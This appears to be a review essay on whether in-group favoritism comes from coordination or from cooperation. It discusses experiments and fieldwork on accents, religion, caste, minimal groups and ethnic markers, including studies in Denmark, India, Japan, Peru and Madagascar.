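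Teaching people each other's conventions separates the two explanations only if outsiders can join the convention. If a village enforces the rule "help whoever comes to market," an outsider can learn it and follow it. If the rule is "help people who were born here," an outsider may know it and still get no credit.

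## Experiments that vary the game

If people use markers only to avoid miscoordination, they should favor insiders when they have to match a partner's choice and treat everyone alike when they divide money. Jensen, Ejstrup and colleagues (2015), in *Testing Theories about Ethnic Markers*, tested this online with 4,603 Danes. Each participant heard four strangers, two local and two from another part of Denmark, describe everyday scenes such as children climbing a tree. The participant then imagined playing three games with each speaker: a dictator game to measure generosity, a trust game to measure trust, and a coordination game in which both players tried to choose the same restaurant. In the coordination game, the participant said how likely the two were to match.

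Participants were more confident that they could coordinate with local speakers. The effect was strong among people who lived in the speaker's own city and weakened with distance. But participants were no more generous to local speakers or trusting of them. Jensen and colleagues conclude that people use a stranger's accent to coordinate rather than to cooperate.

The same people judged the same voices in all three games, which makes the contrast more convincing. If local speakers had simply sounded more likable, participants should have given them more money too. But for most participants, a "local" speaker could live up to 150 kilometers away, so the comparison might have missed a weak preference for giving to people from one's own town.

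The participants' confidence was misplaced. In the whole sample, 68 percent chose a restaurant called Odysseus, compared with 65 percent of those who lived in the same city as the speaker. Two people drawn at random would both have chosen Odysseus 46 percent of the time in the whole sample and 42 percent in the same-city group. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that locals coordinate better. Jensen and colleagues infer that the expectation comes from intuition, not reason.

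This is a problem for the coordination account but doesn't refute it. Most Danes picked Odysseus wherever they lived, so local customs could hardly have helped anyone in this game. People may have carried over an expectation that helps them elsewhere, such as when they arrange to meet a neighbor. The study therefore supports the claim that people associate local accents with easier coordination, but not that the association is accurate.

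### What imaginary money does to the result

Nobody in the Danish study won or lost anything. This probably matters least for the coordination game, where participants reported a belief and had no reason to misreport it, though they had no reason to think hard about it either.

The lack of real money matters more for the dictator game, where participants could be generous to all four speakers and feel fair at no cost. With their own money at stake, they might have given the outsiders less. But favoring the locals would also have cost them nothing, and they did not do it. The result is decent evidence that Danes feel no special generosity toward people with a local accent, but weaker evidence about what they would do with real money.

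In *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes in an Online Dictator Game*, Indian participants were less generous with $10 than with $1 or $5, while the amount at stake had no apparent effect on Americans. The experiment measured generosity in general, so it doesn't show whether real money would widen the gap in how people treat insiders and outsiders.

Accents can affect trust. In a British experiment, *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (2023), players invested more in partners with a standard southern accent than in partners who sounded as if they came from Plymouth, London or Birmingham. But this looks like a response to prestige rather than favoritism toward one's own group. The German listeners in *The Effect of Perceived Regional Accents on Individual Economic Behavior* were deciding whether to cooperate or compete on cognitive tests, so they may have been guessing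 how clever their opponent was.

A defender of the cooperation account could also reply that Danish regional accents are the wrong marker, because someone from Jutland probably doesn't expect favors from everybody else there. A fairer test would use groups that matter more to their members.

### Hindus and Muslims in West Bengal

In *Religious fragmentation, social identity and cooperation* (Chakravarty, Fonseca and colleagues, 2015), 516 Hindu and Muslim villagers in India played a prisoner's dilemma and then a stag hunt. In the dilemma, helping cost 10 rupees and gave the partner 30, the same ratio as in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperated got 80 rupees each, a player who cooperated alone got nothing, and refusing always paid 40. Cooperating therefore paid more on average if the partner was more than 50% likely to cooperate.

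Players took home about 600 rupees for the session, when most farm work paid around 130 a day. They sat at opposite ends of a classroom and could tell the religion of the people across the room from their names and clothing, but did not know which of them was their partner.

These are the percentages who cooperated in villages with roughly equal numbers of Hindus and Muslims:

| | Same religion | Other religion | Religion uncertain |
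|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma, Muslims** | 95 | 66 | 58 |
| **Dilemma, Hindus** | 80 | 61 | 50 |
| **Stag hunt, Muslims** | 68 | 53 | 45 |
| **Stag hunt, Hindus** | 61 | 52 | 36 |

Chakravarty and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the Danish result. With both religions combined, players favored members of their own religion by about 22 percentage points in the dilemma, where helping was costly, and by about 11 points in the stag hunt. Only the gap in the dilemma was statistically significant.

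That doesn't establish that favoritism was stronger in the dilemma. The two gaps differ by 11 points, but a rough calculation from the numbers of players gives that difference a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The games also differed in other ways. Everyone played the dilemma first, and the experimenters presented it as a decision about contributing, while they explained the stag hunt with a story about hunting.

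The safer conclusion is that these villagers favored their own religion when helping was costly. The simple coordination account doesn't predict this, though it could explain it if the villagers treated the dilemma as a stag hunt. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate goodwill from beliefs about what the partner will do.

They regard the stag hunt as a cleaner measure because they think a player's concern for her partner plays no role in it. This seems too strong, because favoritism in a stag hunt can come from goodwill as well as from expectations. Suppose a player values each rupee her partner gets at a quarter of a rupee of her own. If he cooperates, her cooperation raises his payoff from 0 to 80, which is worth 20 to her. She should then cooperate when his chance of cooperating is above 40 percent, instead of 50. The same goodwill would not change her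 choice in the dilemma, where giving him 30 rupees would be worth 7.5 to her and cost her 10.

The results for caste differed from those for religion. Players were more likely to cooperate in the stag hunt, but not in the dilemma, when more of the people across the room belonged to their own caste category. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that this is because beliefs about the partner matter more directly in the stag hunt. The experimenters did not control the caste mix of the sessions, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat "the in-group" as one thing, since the same villagers may use one marker to decide whom to help and another to guess what people will do.

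The last column of the table is also a problem for the coordination account, which predicts that players will cooperate more with a partner of uncertain religion than with a known outsider. If anything, they cooperated less. This result fits Yamagishi's theory better, but only 58 people in two villages played under these conditions.

Players in villages where over 90 percent of people shared a religion cooperated with members of their own religion no more than players in mixed villages cooperated with members of the other religion. In the dilemma, for example, 62 percent of Muslims and 68 percent of Hindus cooperated. Chakravarty and colleagues think that religion becomes a meaningful identity only when another religion is present. McElreath and colleagues predict that ethnic differences will be strongest where groups meet, although their model is about conventions rather than costly help.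 Differences between the villages that the researchers could not measure could also explain the result.

The villagers also played a contest in which each of two players could spend money to try to win 80 rupees. The opponent's religion made no significant difference to how much players spent, although a player who disliked the other religion might have spent more to beat one of its members. The contest therefore does not support the idea that people who favor insiders also want outsiders to lose, but players could only spend multiples of 20 rupees, which may have hidden small differences.

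### Stag hunts that disagree

Other researchers have found clearer favoritism in stag hunts. Imagawa and colleagues cite three such studies: Ahmed (2007), which used trivial groups; Stoddard and Leibbrandt (2014), which looked at nationality; and Peryman and Kelsey (2021). Imagawa and colleagues measured expectations as well as choices in their own experiment, but these earlier studies did not measure expectations. According to Jansson and Eriksson's review of earlier work, even a label such as "heads" or "tails" can be enough to produce favoritism, provided players know that their partner has the same one.

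Imagawa and colleagues cite one exception, *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate* (Brooks, Hoff and Pandey, 2018). Brooks, Hoff and Pandey recruited high-caste and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, northern India. Each man played five rounds with one partner of his own caste status and five with one partner of the other status. He knew each partner's status but not his identity. If both men cooperated, each gained 4 rupees. A man who cooperated alone lost 3, and a man who refused gained 1 whatever his partner did. A man therefore gained more on average by cooperating if his partner's chance of cooperating was above about 57 percent.

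By the last round of a pairing, both men were cooperating in 73 percent of low-caste pairs, 50 percent of mixed pairs and 32 percent of high-caste pairs. So low-caste men did better with their own group than with outsiders, and the reverse was true of high-caste men.

Initial distrust of either group didn't cause this. In the first round with a new partner, both high-caste and low-caste men were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate with an outsider than with an insider, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate trust game, investors were slightly more willing to invest when both players were high-caste.

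After cooperating alone and losing 3 rupees, 68 percent of men in low-caste pairs cooperated again in the next round, compared with 32 percent in high-caste pairs. The difference remained when Brooks and colleagues controlled for wealth and education. They think many high-caste men took the loss as an insult and retaliated by refusing to cooperate.

Brooks and colleagues also gave other men in the region short stories in which one man harms another without clearly breaking the law. When asked what they would have done in the injured man's place, 37 percent of high-caste men described an aggressive response, compared with 17 percent of low-caste men. The survey makes it plausible that ideas about honor caused the difference, but Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental proof.

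If they are right, sharing a norm with a partner does not always help. Two high-caste men may agree that a slight deserves retaliation, and therefore be unable to recover from a single mistake. McElreath and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because in it a shared convention always produces a match.

The study also answers a somewhat different question from the others, namely what people do before they have any experience of a partner. Imagawa and colleagues had each person play once with each kind of partner and gave no results between rounds, whereas the final figures from Uttar Pradesh also reflect how each caste handles disappointment. Comparing first choices therefore narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because the men in Uttar Pradesh showed no favoritism in their first choices either.

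The payoffs could also explain some disagreements. Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2015) studied a series of stag hunts and a centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum. People paired with outsiders were more likely to act as though their partner were choosing at random.

Someone who thinks outsiders choose at random expects them to hunt stag half the time. In Aumann's version of the game, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will hunt stag is above seven eighths, so she will hunt rabbits with outsiders. If the threshold were one third, she would hunt stag with outsiders too, and an experimenter might find no favoritism even though her view of outsiders was the same.

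In West Bengal the threshold was one half, so a player who expected their partner to choose at random had no reason to prefer either action. About 52 percent of the villagers cooperated with outsiders. This near-even split may be a coincidence, because the threshold in Imagawa and colleagues' game was also one half, and 66 percent of their participants cooperated with outsiders.

### Shapes that acquire a meaning

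In all these studies, participants already had opinions about the groups or received a label from the experimenter. Efferson and colleagues instead used only coordination games and varied whether a marker could become a predictor of behavior.

Each population consisted of ten players in two groups of five. Everyone chose between two behaviors, A and B. In one group, two players who matched on A earned 41 points each and two who matched on B earned 21. In the other group, B was the better choice. Players who failed to match earned 1 point. Players didn't know which group they were in, and in every period one randomly chosen player from each group swapped places.

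Each session had 80 periods. In each period, players chose their behavior and their shape, a triangle or a circle, before the swap. After the swap, they asked for either a partner with the same shape or any partner from their group.

At first the shapes meant nothing. Players who had just earned 41 points usually kept both their behavior and their shape. If, by chance, slightly more of the successful A players had triangles, that association survived into the next period, and new arrivals with other combinations could add to it. Players who switched from both A and triangle to B and circle also preserved the association, while those who changed only their behavior or only their shape weakened it.

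The researchers used sessions with randomly reassigned shapes as a control, and later ran three conditions with the 1-point fee for a same-shape partner. Here is how often players asked for one late in the session:

| | Did shapes come to predict behavior? | Fee | Requests for same shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players keep their chosen shapes** | Yes | None | 87% |
| **Shapes reassigned at random** | No | None | About 50% |
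| **Players keep their chosen shapes** | Yes | 1 point | 55–60% |
| **A and B equally good for everyone** | No | 1 point | 15–25% |
| **Shape fixed after the first period** | No | 1 point | 15–25% |

The fee made requests less common in every condition, but the gap in requests between informative and uninformative shapes stayed at about 35 to 40 percentage points. Favoritism also grew as it became profitable. In the first five periods without a fee, players who asked for their own shape earned about the same whether or not the experimenters reassigned shapes. By the last five periods, they earned significantly more when players kept their shapes. Over the whole session, players who kept their shapes averaged 27.5 points per period, and those with reassigned shapes averaged 20.8.

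Players were not perfectly rational about paying for a same-shape partner. For a player using the better behavior in her group, a match was worth 40 points more than a mismatch, so the fee was worth paying if a same-shape partner raised her chance of a match by 2.5 percentage points. Yet more than 40 percent of players did not ask for one, even when shapes had become informative. Some of them probably hadn't noticed how informative the shapes were.

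The experiment is good evidence that a need to coordinate is enough to create a preference for one's own group. It cannot show that coordination is the only source of such preferences, because players could show favoritism only in their choice of partner and could not make a sacrifice for someone with the same shape.

The experiment by Efferson and colleagues also tests only part of the theory by McElreath and colleagues. In their model, two groups can keep different conventions even when the conventions are equally good. In the experiment, the groups stayed different because behavior A paid better in one and behavior B paid better in the other. When the researchers made the two behaviors equally good, everybody soon chose A.

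We would expect this from the model, given how often players moved between groups. One player in five moved each period, eight times the rate in the 2003 simulation where marked groups formed. The players in Ozaita and colleagues' study also ignored their colored hats when both actions were equally good, and a simulation whose agents ignored the hats matched their behavior better than one whose agents could use them. These experiments show that markers can acquire meaning when something besides imitation keeps the groups' conventions different, but they have not shown that imitation alone can keep equally good conventions different long enough for this to happen.

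### From present behavior to origins

Varying the game can show what people respond to now. The Danish participants distinguished between matching a stranger's choice and giving the stranger money. The villagers in West Bengal paid to help people of their own religion, so any explanation has to include either goodwill or an expectation that others will return or match their help. The players with triangles and circles developed favoritism where nobody needed costly help, so the cooperation account cannot explain all favoritism.

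These results don't show why the tendency first evolved. A Dane might expect to coordinate well with local speakers because natural selection favored such expectations, or because she has noticed that her neighbors know the same restaurants. Either way, she would give the same answers in all three games. Also, a preference that evolved to direct help toward insiders might not show up when the money is imaginary and the insider is a voice on a website.

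The experiment by Efferson and colleagues shows that people who need to coordinate can gain by favoring those who share their marker, in this case a shape. It does not show that such gains produced an inflexible bias, as Efferson and colleagues suggest. Their players learned to favor people with the same shape within one session, and people who learn this quickly may not need an inherited bias.

Tucker and colleagues (2021), who studied ethnic identity in Madagascar, point out that ethnic markers may also serve different functions today than they did when the groups formed. The grain trader's ancestors might have used accent to judge who would lend them seed, while she might use it only to judge which measure to bring. No game she plays today could reveal that change.

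## Experiments on expectations and goodwill

The villagers in West Bengal who paid to help people of their own religion may have cared more about them or expected more from them. Experiments can separate these motives by hiding the player's group from the partner. Favoritism that comes from goodwill should persist, but not favoritism that comes from expecting insiders to favor other insiders.

Jin and Yamagishi (1997), in *Group heuristics in social dilemma*, used this method with 78 people who played a prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, both players knew that they shared a group. In the other, the player knew but the partner did not. Players cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders in the first condition, but the two rates did not differ significantly in the second.

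Jin and Yamagishi took this as evidence against three rival explanations: that people feel closer to insiders, that they identify with their group, or that they think insiders are better people. If any of these were the reason, a player should favor an insider whether or not the insider knows the player's group. The third explanation also concerns expectations, but a player who thought that insiders cooperate with everyone would have expected cooperation in both conditions. These players seem to have expected insiders to cooperate only with other insiders.

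An experiment that Jansson and Eriksson describe found the same thing among recipients. People chose to receive an unknown sum from either an insider or an outsider. They strongly preferred the insider, but only when they believed the insider knew which group they were in.

In the classic minimal-group task, people divide points they cannot keep. But as Everett and colleagues recount, Rabbie and other critics pointed out that everyone who gives points also receives them from others. Someone who gives more to insiders may believe that they are doing the same for her. In a later experiment by Locksley and colleagues, people discriminated less after learning that the other participants weren't discriminating.

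Jin and Yamagishi tested only 78 people, so they could have missed a weak preference for insiders who didn't know the player's group. But Mifune and Yamagishi (2015) found the same pattern among 92 non-students. When both players knew they shared a group, people who were more afraid of others' disapproval showed more favoritism.

### Asking players what they expect

In these experiments, researchers inferred expectations from choices. Imagawa et al. instead asked 287 people in Japan directly about their expectations in an online stag hunt. The participants had chosen between pairs of paintings, and Imagawa et al. put them all in the group of Klee admirers regardless of their choices.

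Two players who cooperated would get 200 yen each, and one who cooperated alone would get nothing. Refusing always paid 100. After each choice, participants predicted what their partner would do:

| Partner | Cooperated | Expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | 78% | 81% |
| **Unlabeled stranger** | 71% | 71% |
| **Outsider** | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more cooperation from the insider than from the outsider were far more likely to favor the insider. To measure goodwill, Imagawa et al. also had participants divide money between themselves and each kind of partner. Being more generous to insiders in this task did not predict favoritism in the stag hunt, and the link between expectations and favoritism remained when the researchers accounted for generosity.

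Imagawa et al. warn against concluding that the expectations caused the choices, because participants stated their expectations after choosing. Someone who has just cooperated may say that her partner will cooperate too, to make her choice look sensible. The researchers recommend asking for expectations first.

The payoffs also made goodwill hard to detect. As in the West Bengal stag hunt, a player who values her partner's money at a quarter of her own will cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that he will too, instead of the 50 percent she would need if she cared only about her own money. Her goodwill would therefore change her choice only if her estimate fell between 40 and 50 percent. This makes the study good evidence that people expect more cooperation from insiders, but weaker evidence that they don't care more about them.

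Imagawa et al. note that refusing guarantees 100 yen in their game, which appeals to cautious players and may make expectations matter more than they otherwise would. They suggest repeating the study with a game in which refusing a cooperative partner pays the least.

The unexpected gap between strangers and outsiders also matched differences in expectations, not in generosity. Earlier experiments have rarely found such a gap, and Imagawa et al. want to test whether it reappears in a more controlled setting than an online survey.

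Participants were about right about insiders: they expected 81 percent to cooperate, and 78 percent did. The Danes who expected to coordinate better with local speakers were wrong. In a stag hunt, though, such an expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone in the Klee group thinks the other members will cooperate, each does best by cooperating, even though a taste for Klee has nothing to do with being cooperative. The label could then work like a convention, but this doesn't explain why people expected more cooperation from Klee admirers in the first place.

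### Expecting a match or expecting a favor

The results in the table fit both the coordination account and Yamagishi's theory that groups return favors, but they differ on what people expect. In the coordination account, a player needs to guess what her partner is about to do. In Yamagishi's theory, she also cares about what other members will do later if she gets a reputation for letting insiders down.

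*Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* separated expectations from goodwill with a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The 89 participants moved second, after their partner had cooperated fully, so they did not have to guess what their partner would do.

The participants still favored insiders, but only when both players knew each other's group. Neither a guess about the partner's move nor goodwill can explain this, because participants with goodwill toward insiders should have favored them even when the first player didn't know the participant's group. Concern for one's reputation among insiders explains why they favored insiders in one case and not the other. A defender of the coordination account could reply that people were following a rule they had learned in groups that punish ingratitude, but that rule is about returning costly help, not about choosing the same measures or restaurants.

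Having to guess what a partner will do seems to increase favoritism. *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, the 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, found stronger favoritism when players chose at the same time than when one chose after the other. Players who choose at the same time have to rely on expectations, and the partner's group is often the only information they have.

Expectations also matter when groups are based on moral beliefs rather than a taste in painting. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* reports stronger favoritism in these groups and attributes it to what people expected from insiders. It finds no sign of greater hostility to outsiders.

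### Giving to insiders who cannot know

If people follow a fixed rule of helping insiders, like the ethnocentric agents in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, they should give more to an insider than to an outsider even when the recipient can't return the favor or learn that the giver belongs to the same group. Such giving would be the best evidence for goodwill and would favor the cooperation account.

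In *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) used a dictator game to test a rival theory, that sharing a group makes people less greedy toward one another. Givers favored insiders only when the recipient knew the giver's group, whereas the theory predicts that they would favor insiders either way.

Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, then tested whether a hint of being watched would restore the favoritism. Students at Hokkaido University divided 900 yen with a recipient who would never learn the giver's group. To make this convincing, the researchers had givers peel the label showing their group off the decision sheet and the envelope.

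In the first experiment, all 84 givers sat at a computer that displayed a drawing of eyes in the style of kabuki makeup. Of those paired with an insider, 64 percent split the money equally, compared with 43 percent of those paired with an outsider. In the second experiment, 142 students saw either eyes or a picture of a green field. Those who saw eyes gave more to insiders than to outsiders, while those who saw the field gave slightly more to outsiders, though this last difference could easily be due to chance.

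The drawing of eyes probably triggered a habit of treating insiders well when someone might be looking, rather than a calculation of what the students would gain, since a drawing can't report what they do. Mifune and colleagues acknowledge that the habit could come from fear of punishment instead of hope for later favors. They doubt it, because other research suggests that people in minimal groups don't punish the way people in real groups do. They also don't know whether the students thought the eyes belonged to insiders.

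The lack of favoritism without eyes is weak evidence against goodwill, because the experiment was unlikely to detect goodwill of ordinary strength. Only 62 students saw the field. If half of them had an insider as a partner, the difference in giving had to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, but the average difference in games of this type is 0.19, according to the meta-analysis.

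A later study did find favoritism toward insiders who couldn't know that the giver shared their group. Kajiwara et al. (2022) asked 176 Kyoto University students to imagine receiving 300 yen and deciding how much to give a partner, who would receive double that amount. Students favored insiders by 0.67 standard deviations when both players knew each other's group, and by 0.41 when the partner did not know the student's group.

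These are the results of the experiments that hid the player's group:

| Experiment | Game | Favoritism when both know | Favoritism when only the player knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jin and Yamagishi** | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| **Mifune and Yamagishi** | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| ***Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*** | Prisoner's dilemma, moving second | Yes | No |
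| **Yamagishi and Mifune** | Dictator game | Yes | No |
| **Mifune and colleagues** | Dictator game | Not tested | Only with eyes on the screen |
| **Kajiwara et al.** | Imaginary prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes, but weaker |

Romano and colleagues compared real with imaginary payments in Brazil, India and Poland and found no difference in favoritism. This is a reason not to dismiss the last row, even though the money was imaginary and generosity cost the students nothing. Kajiwara et al. also tested more people than the other experiments did, and each student made all the choices, which makes a weak preference easier to detect.

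Kajiwara et al. accept that Yamagishi's theory can't explain favoritism toward insiders who don't know the giver's group. They suggest it may come from identifying with the group or from goodwill. They also measured fear of disapproval from insiders, which had a correlation of 0.15 with favoritism when both players knew each other's group and 0.13 when only one did. The second correlation was not statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that reputation matters in one case and not in the other. They estimate that a study would need about 350 people to settle this.

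They cite *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* (2015) as another of the few studies that found favoritism under these conditions. Yamagishi, who proposed the theory of returned favors, helped run most of the experiments that support it. Mifune worked on several of them and also co-wrote the study by Kajiwara et al.

Other evidence for goodwill comes from experiments that did not hide the giver's group. Everett and colleagues describe a study by Hein and colleagues in which people could accept physical pain to spare someone else. Activity in a brain area important for empathy best predicted whether they helped an insider. This suggests they cared about the insider's suffering, though it doesn't show that they would have done the same for an insider who could never find out. Everett and colleagues also cite work by Simpson, which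 found that sharing a group changed how much weight people put on a partner's payoff, not what they expected the partner to do.

In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), people favored insiders in every country. Those who scored as prosocial on a separate test discriminated more than those who scored as selfish. We would expect this if favoritism came from goodwill, because someone who doesn't care about others has no goodwill to distribute unequally. But prosocial people may also be more willing to help when they expect help in return.

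Reputation and expected favors seem to explain much of the favoritism in minimal groups, but some goodwill probably remains when neither can affect the choice. If the figures from Kajiwara et al. are typical, the remaining favoritism is about three fifths as large as when both players know each other's group. The other experiments suggest a smaller share, or none.

### How strong and how common favoritism is

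Across all types of game, the meta-analysis found favoritism of 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person paired with an insider would be more cooperative than one paired with an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favoritism. The figure is 55 percent for dictator games and similar games, and 62 percent for social dilemmas and other situations where players depend on each other.

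Concern for reputation could produce some of the smaller figure, because recipients in a dictator game may know the giver's group, as they did in one of Yamagishi and Mifune's conditions. We therefore can't simply treat that figure as goodwill and the difference between the two as expectations. Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis found stronger favoritism when both players know they share a group, which also suggests a role for reputation. They found that people treated insiders especially well, rather than outsiders especially badly.

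Romano and colleagues examined how widespread favoritism is in a dilemma by testing 18,411 people in 42 nations that together hold about 73 percent of the world's population. Participants had 10 units of money, imaginary in most cases, and could give any number of them to a partner, who would receive double the amount. Each person made this decision for 12 different partners.

On average, people favored compatriots by 0.22 standard deviations over foreigners and people of unknown nationality. The effect was statistically significant in 39 nations and was in the same direction in the other three. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but it varied far more among people within a nation than between nations. The rule of law, religiosity and the prevalence of disease did not predict which nations showed more favoritism.

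Participants expected more from compatriots, and those expectations were correlated with favoritism. Romano and colleagues estimated the whole effect at 0.29 and the part mediated by expectations at 0.06. If both figures are on the same scale, expectations explain only about a fifth of the favoritism, much less than the stag hunt in Japan might suggest. Goodwill can matter more in this dilemma because giving a unit leaves the giver worse off whatever the partner does.

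Romano and colleagues also consider whether people favored compatriots because they were less uncertain about them, an explanation close to the coordination account. They reject this because predictions about compatriots varied as much as predictions about everyone else. But this variation may reflect disagreement between participants rather than how unsure each of them was, since people can all be confident and still make different predictions.

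One result fits poorly with Yamagishi's theory. If people favor insiders to protect their reputation, they should do so more when their choices are public. In half of the decisions, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choice on a website. They gave more to everyone in these cases, but their favoritism was no stronger than in private. However, the website identified people only by a nickname of two letters and two numbers, so participants had little reputation to protect. The researchers also varied who could see the choice, not whether the partner knew the player's nationality, so this doesn't directly contradict Jin and Yamagishi's result.

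Real groups may work differently from minimal ones. Mifune and colleagues mention a 2003 experiment by Makimura and Yamagishi with groups whose members interacted face to face. In those groups, it made no difference whether the partner knew that the player was a fellow member. People who know each other may have come to like each other, or may be so used to helping that they no longer ask who will find out. Either way, we can't assume that the grain trader would stop helping her neighbors if they couldn't tell who had helped them, even if students in a newly formed Klee group would.

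## Field studies of ethnic boundaries

Unlike students in a newly formed Klee group, members of a real ethnic group have grown up together and have traded, or perhaps fought, with neighboring groups. Fieldwork can show whether people with such a history use ethnic markers when they punish a thief or pick a work partner. But researchers can't randomly assign people to ethnic groups, so they can't easily separate the effect of a marker from the effects of other differences between the groups.

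The anthropologists Cristina Moya and Robert Boyd argued in 2015 that ethnicity is not a single phenomenon. *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict* (Tucker, Ringen and colleagues, 2021) recounts their view that different kinds of groups have different features of ethnic groups, and that each may have evolved for its own reasons. Stereotyping, favoritism and hostility would then be separate adaptations, and different boundaries could trigger them. If so, the coordination and cooperation accounts may each be right about different behaviors. The grain trader might guess from a stranger's accent which measure he uses, but ask which village he comes from before deciding whether to lend him money.

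### A language boundary in Peru

Some of the evidence for this view comes from Huatasani, a farming and herding district in southern Peru where Moya has worked since 2007. It lies on the boundary between Quechua and Aymara, which are mutually unintelligible languages. According to *Cristina Moya*, a University of Sheffield page about the fieldwork, 70 percent of residents are native Quechua speakers and 15 percent are native Aymara speakers. Residents can usually still talk to each other, because many older people speak both languages and most people under 50 speak Spanish.

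In *Boundaries, what are they good for?*, Moya (2021) describes Huatasani as a strong test of whether language alone divides people. The two language groups there do the same kinds of work, practice the same religion and differ little in status or power.

Moya asked Quechua speakers what they would do about a thief. Fewer than half said they would call the authorities or physically punish the thief if he or she came from their own village. About 70 percent said they would if the thief came from another village, whether Quechua-speaking or Aymara-speaking. In a dictator game with real money, participants divided a sum between an anonymous person from their own village and one from another village. They gave more than half to the fellow villager and treated Quechua-speaking and Aymara-speaking outsiders about equally.

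Adults in Huatasani also made little use of language when predicting what people are like. Moya (2013), in *Evolved priors for ethnolinguistic categorization*, had raised the possibility that people evolved to rely especially on ethnic categories when they know little about a stranger. But when the adults heard that two fictional characters shared a language, fewer than half predicted that the two would be culturally similar, compared with about 70 percent when the characters shared an occupation.

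People in Huatasani therefore seem to use occupation to predict what others are like and village to decide whom to favor, as we would expect if Moya and Boyd are right. Avoiding miscoordination could explain the use of occupation, which may tell people about others' habits. Supporting cooperation could explain favoritism by village, since residents organize most of their collective work at that level.

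The evidence for this division of labor is incomplete. Moya measured predictions about people with the same occupation, not whether anyone preferred to deal with them. Favoring a fellow villager in the dictator game cost participants nothing, because they were dividing money between two other people. Villagers could also be lenient with each other because they are relatives or acquaintances, not only because they are partners in collective work.

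Comparisons across many societies partly support the idea that ethnocentrism is several phenomena. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, distinguish avoiding outsiders, trusting insiders more, favoring insiders, finding it more acceptable to harm outsiders, and thinking one's own group better. They cite a study of 186 small-scale societies in which people's sense of belonging to their ethnic group was unrelated to their hostility toward outsiders.

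However, Hruschka and Henrich also report that avoidance, favoritism and belief in the group's superiority are highly correlated across countries. Hostility may be separate from these three, but their correlation doesn't show that they have a single psychological cause. Weak courts, for example, could lead people both to avoid outsiders and to favor insiders.

### Visible markers without favoritism in Madagascar

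Tucker and colleagues studied three groups in southwestern Madagascar that mark their differences but deal with each other constantly. The Masikoro have a reputation as farmers and herders, the Mikea as forest foragers, and the Vezo as sailors and fishers, although many people do work associated with another group. The groups intermarry and share a dialect. Masikoro buy fish from Vezo merchants, who depend on Masikoro for rice, maize and manioc.

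In four experiments, 355 adults from six villages sorted photographs of strangers who lived at least 65 kilometers away. In three of them, participants guessed each stranger's ethnic group:

| How the strangers appeared | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **In everyday clothes** | 65% | 33% |
| **Posing as members of their group** | 80% | 33% |
| **As they came to market** | 59% | 50% |

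People could therefore read each other's markers fairly well from everyday clothes, but hardly better than chance at the market. (Chance was higher there because participants had only two groups to choose from.)

In the fourth experiment, 89 participants imagined joining a team of six for a building job far from home. The team that cooperated best would earn double pay, and the one that cooperated worst would earn half. Participants picked the five strangers they would most like to work with, then the five they would least like to.

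Participants were about as likely to reject members of their own group as to pick them. The estimated difference was 3 percentage points against insiders, with a 90 percent interval from 28 points against them to 23 points in their favor. This rules out a very strong preference for insiders but not a moderate one. The photographs also showed people in everyday clothes, so participants who wanted to pick insiders would sometimes have failed to recognize them.

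When participants explained their choices, only four mentioned ethnicity as a reason for trusting someone, and three of them were choosing a member of another group. Most talked about character, such as whether a person looked calm, lazy or willing to take orders. Some also considered strength or cooking skills, even though the instructions emphasized trust.

Neither account easily explains this. The cooperation account predicts that people will want insiders on a team whose pay depends on everyone's effort, especially since the story warned that bad teammates might steal their wages on the way home. The coordination account predicts that strangers doing an unfamiliar job will find it easier to work with people who share their habits. The 2003 model by McElreath and colleagues also implies that markers should last only if they signal a difference in conventions.

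Stereotypes did not seem to guide the choices either. In a separate survey of 150 people, 98 percent said that a thief is most likely to be Masikoro, including every Masikoro participant. Yet nobody in the team experiment gave ethnicity as a reason for distrusting a stranger. This supports Moya and Boyd's view that stereotyping and favoritism can occur without each other, although people may have been reluctant to give that reason.

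### How much the groups differ

The groups may have so little reason to prefer insiders because their norms are so similar. Tucker and colleagues measured this with cultural *F*ST, the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups instead of within them. It is 0 if the groups answer alike, and 1 if everyone agrees with their own group and disagrees with the other. For two groups of equal size and a norm that people either hold or don't,

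*F*ST = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / [4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that hold the norm and *p̄* is their average. If 90 percent of the grain trader's group and 10 percent of the other group use sacks, *F*ST is 0.64.

The top of the fraction, (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², is also the average advantage of dealing with insiders, which is how much more likely two members of the same group are to share the norm than two people from different groups. Since the bottom of the fraction is never more than 1, this advantage can't be larger than *F*ST.

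Between the Malagasy groups, *F*ST was 0.04 to 0.07 for questions about social organization, food taboos and supernatural beliefs, about the same as between villages. Choosing an insider would therefore raise the chance of agreement by at most about 7 percentage points. If agreement added 0.5 to the value of a deal, as a match does for the grain trader, a deal with an insider would be worth at most 0.035 more on average. A participant could reasonably ignore such a small advantage and pick someone who looked honest.

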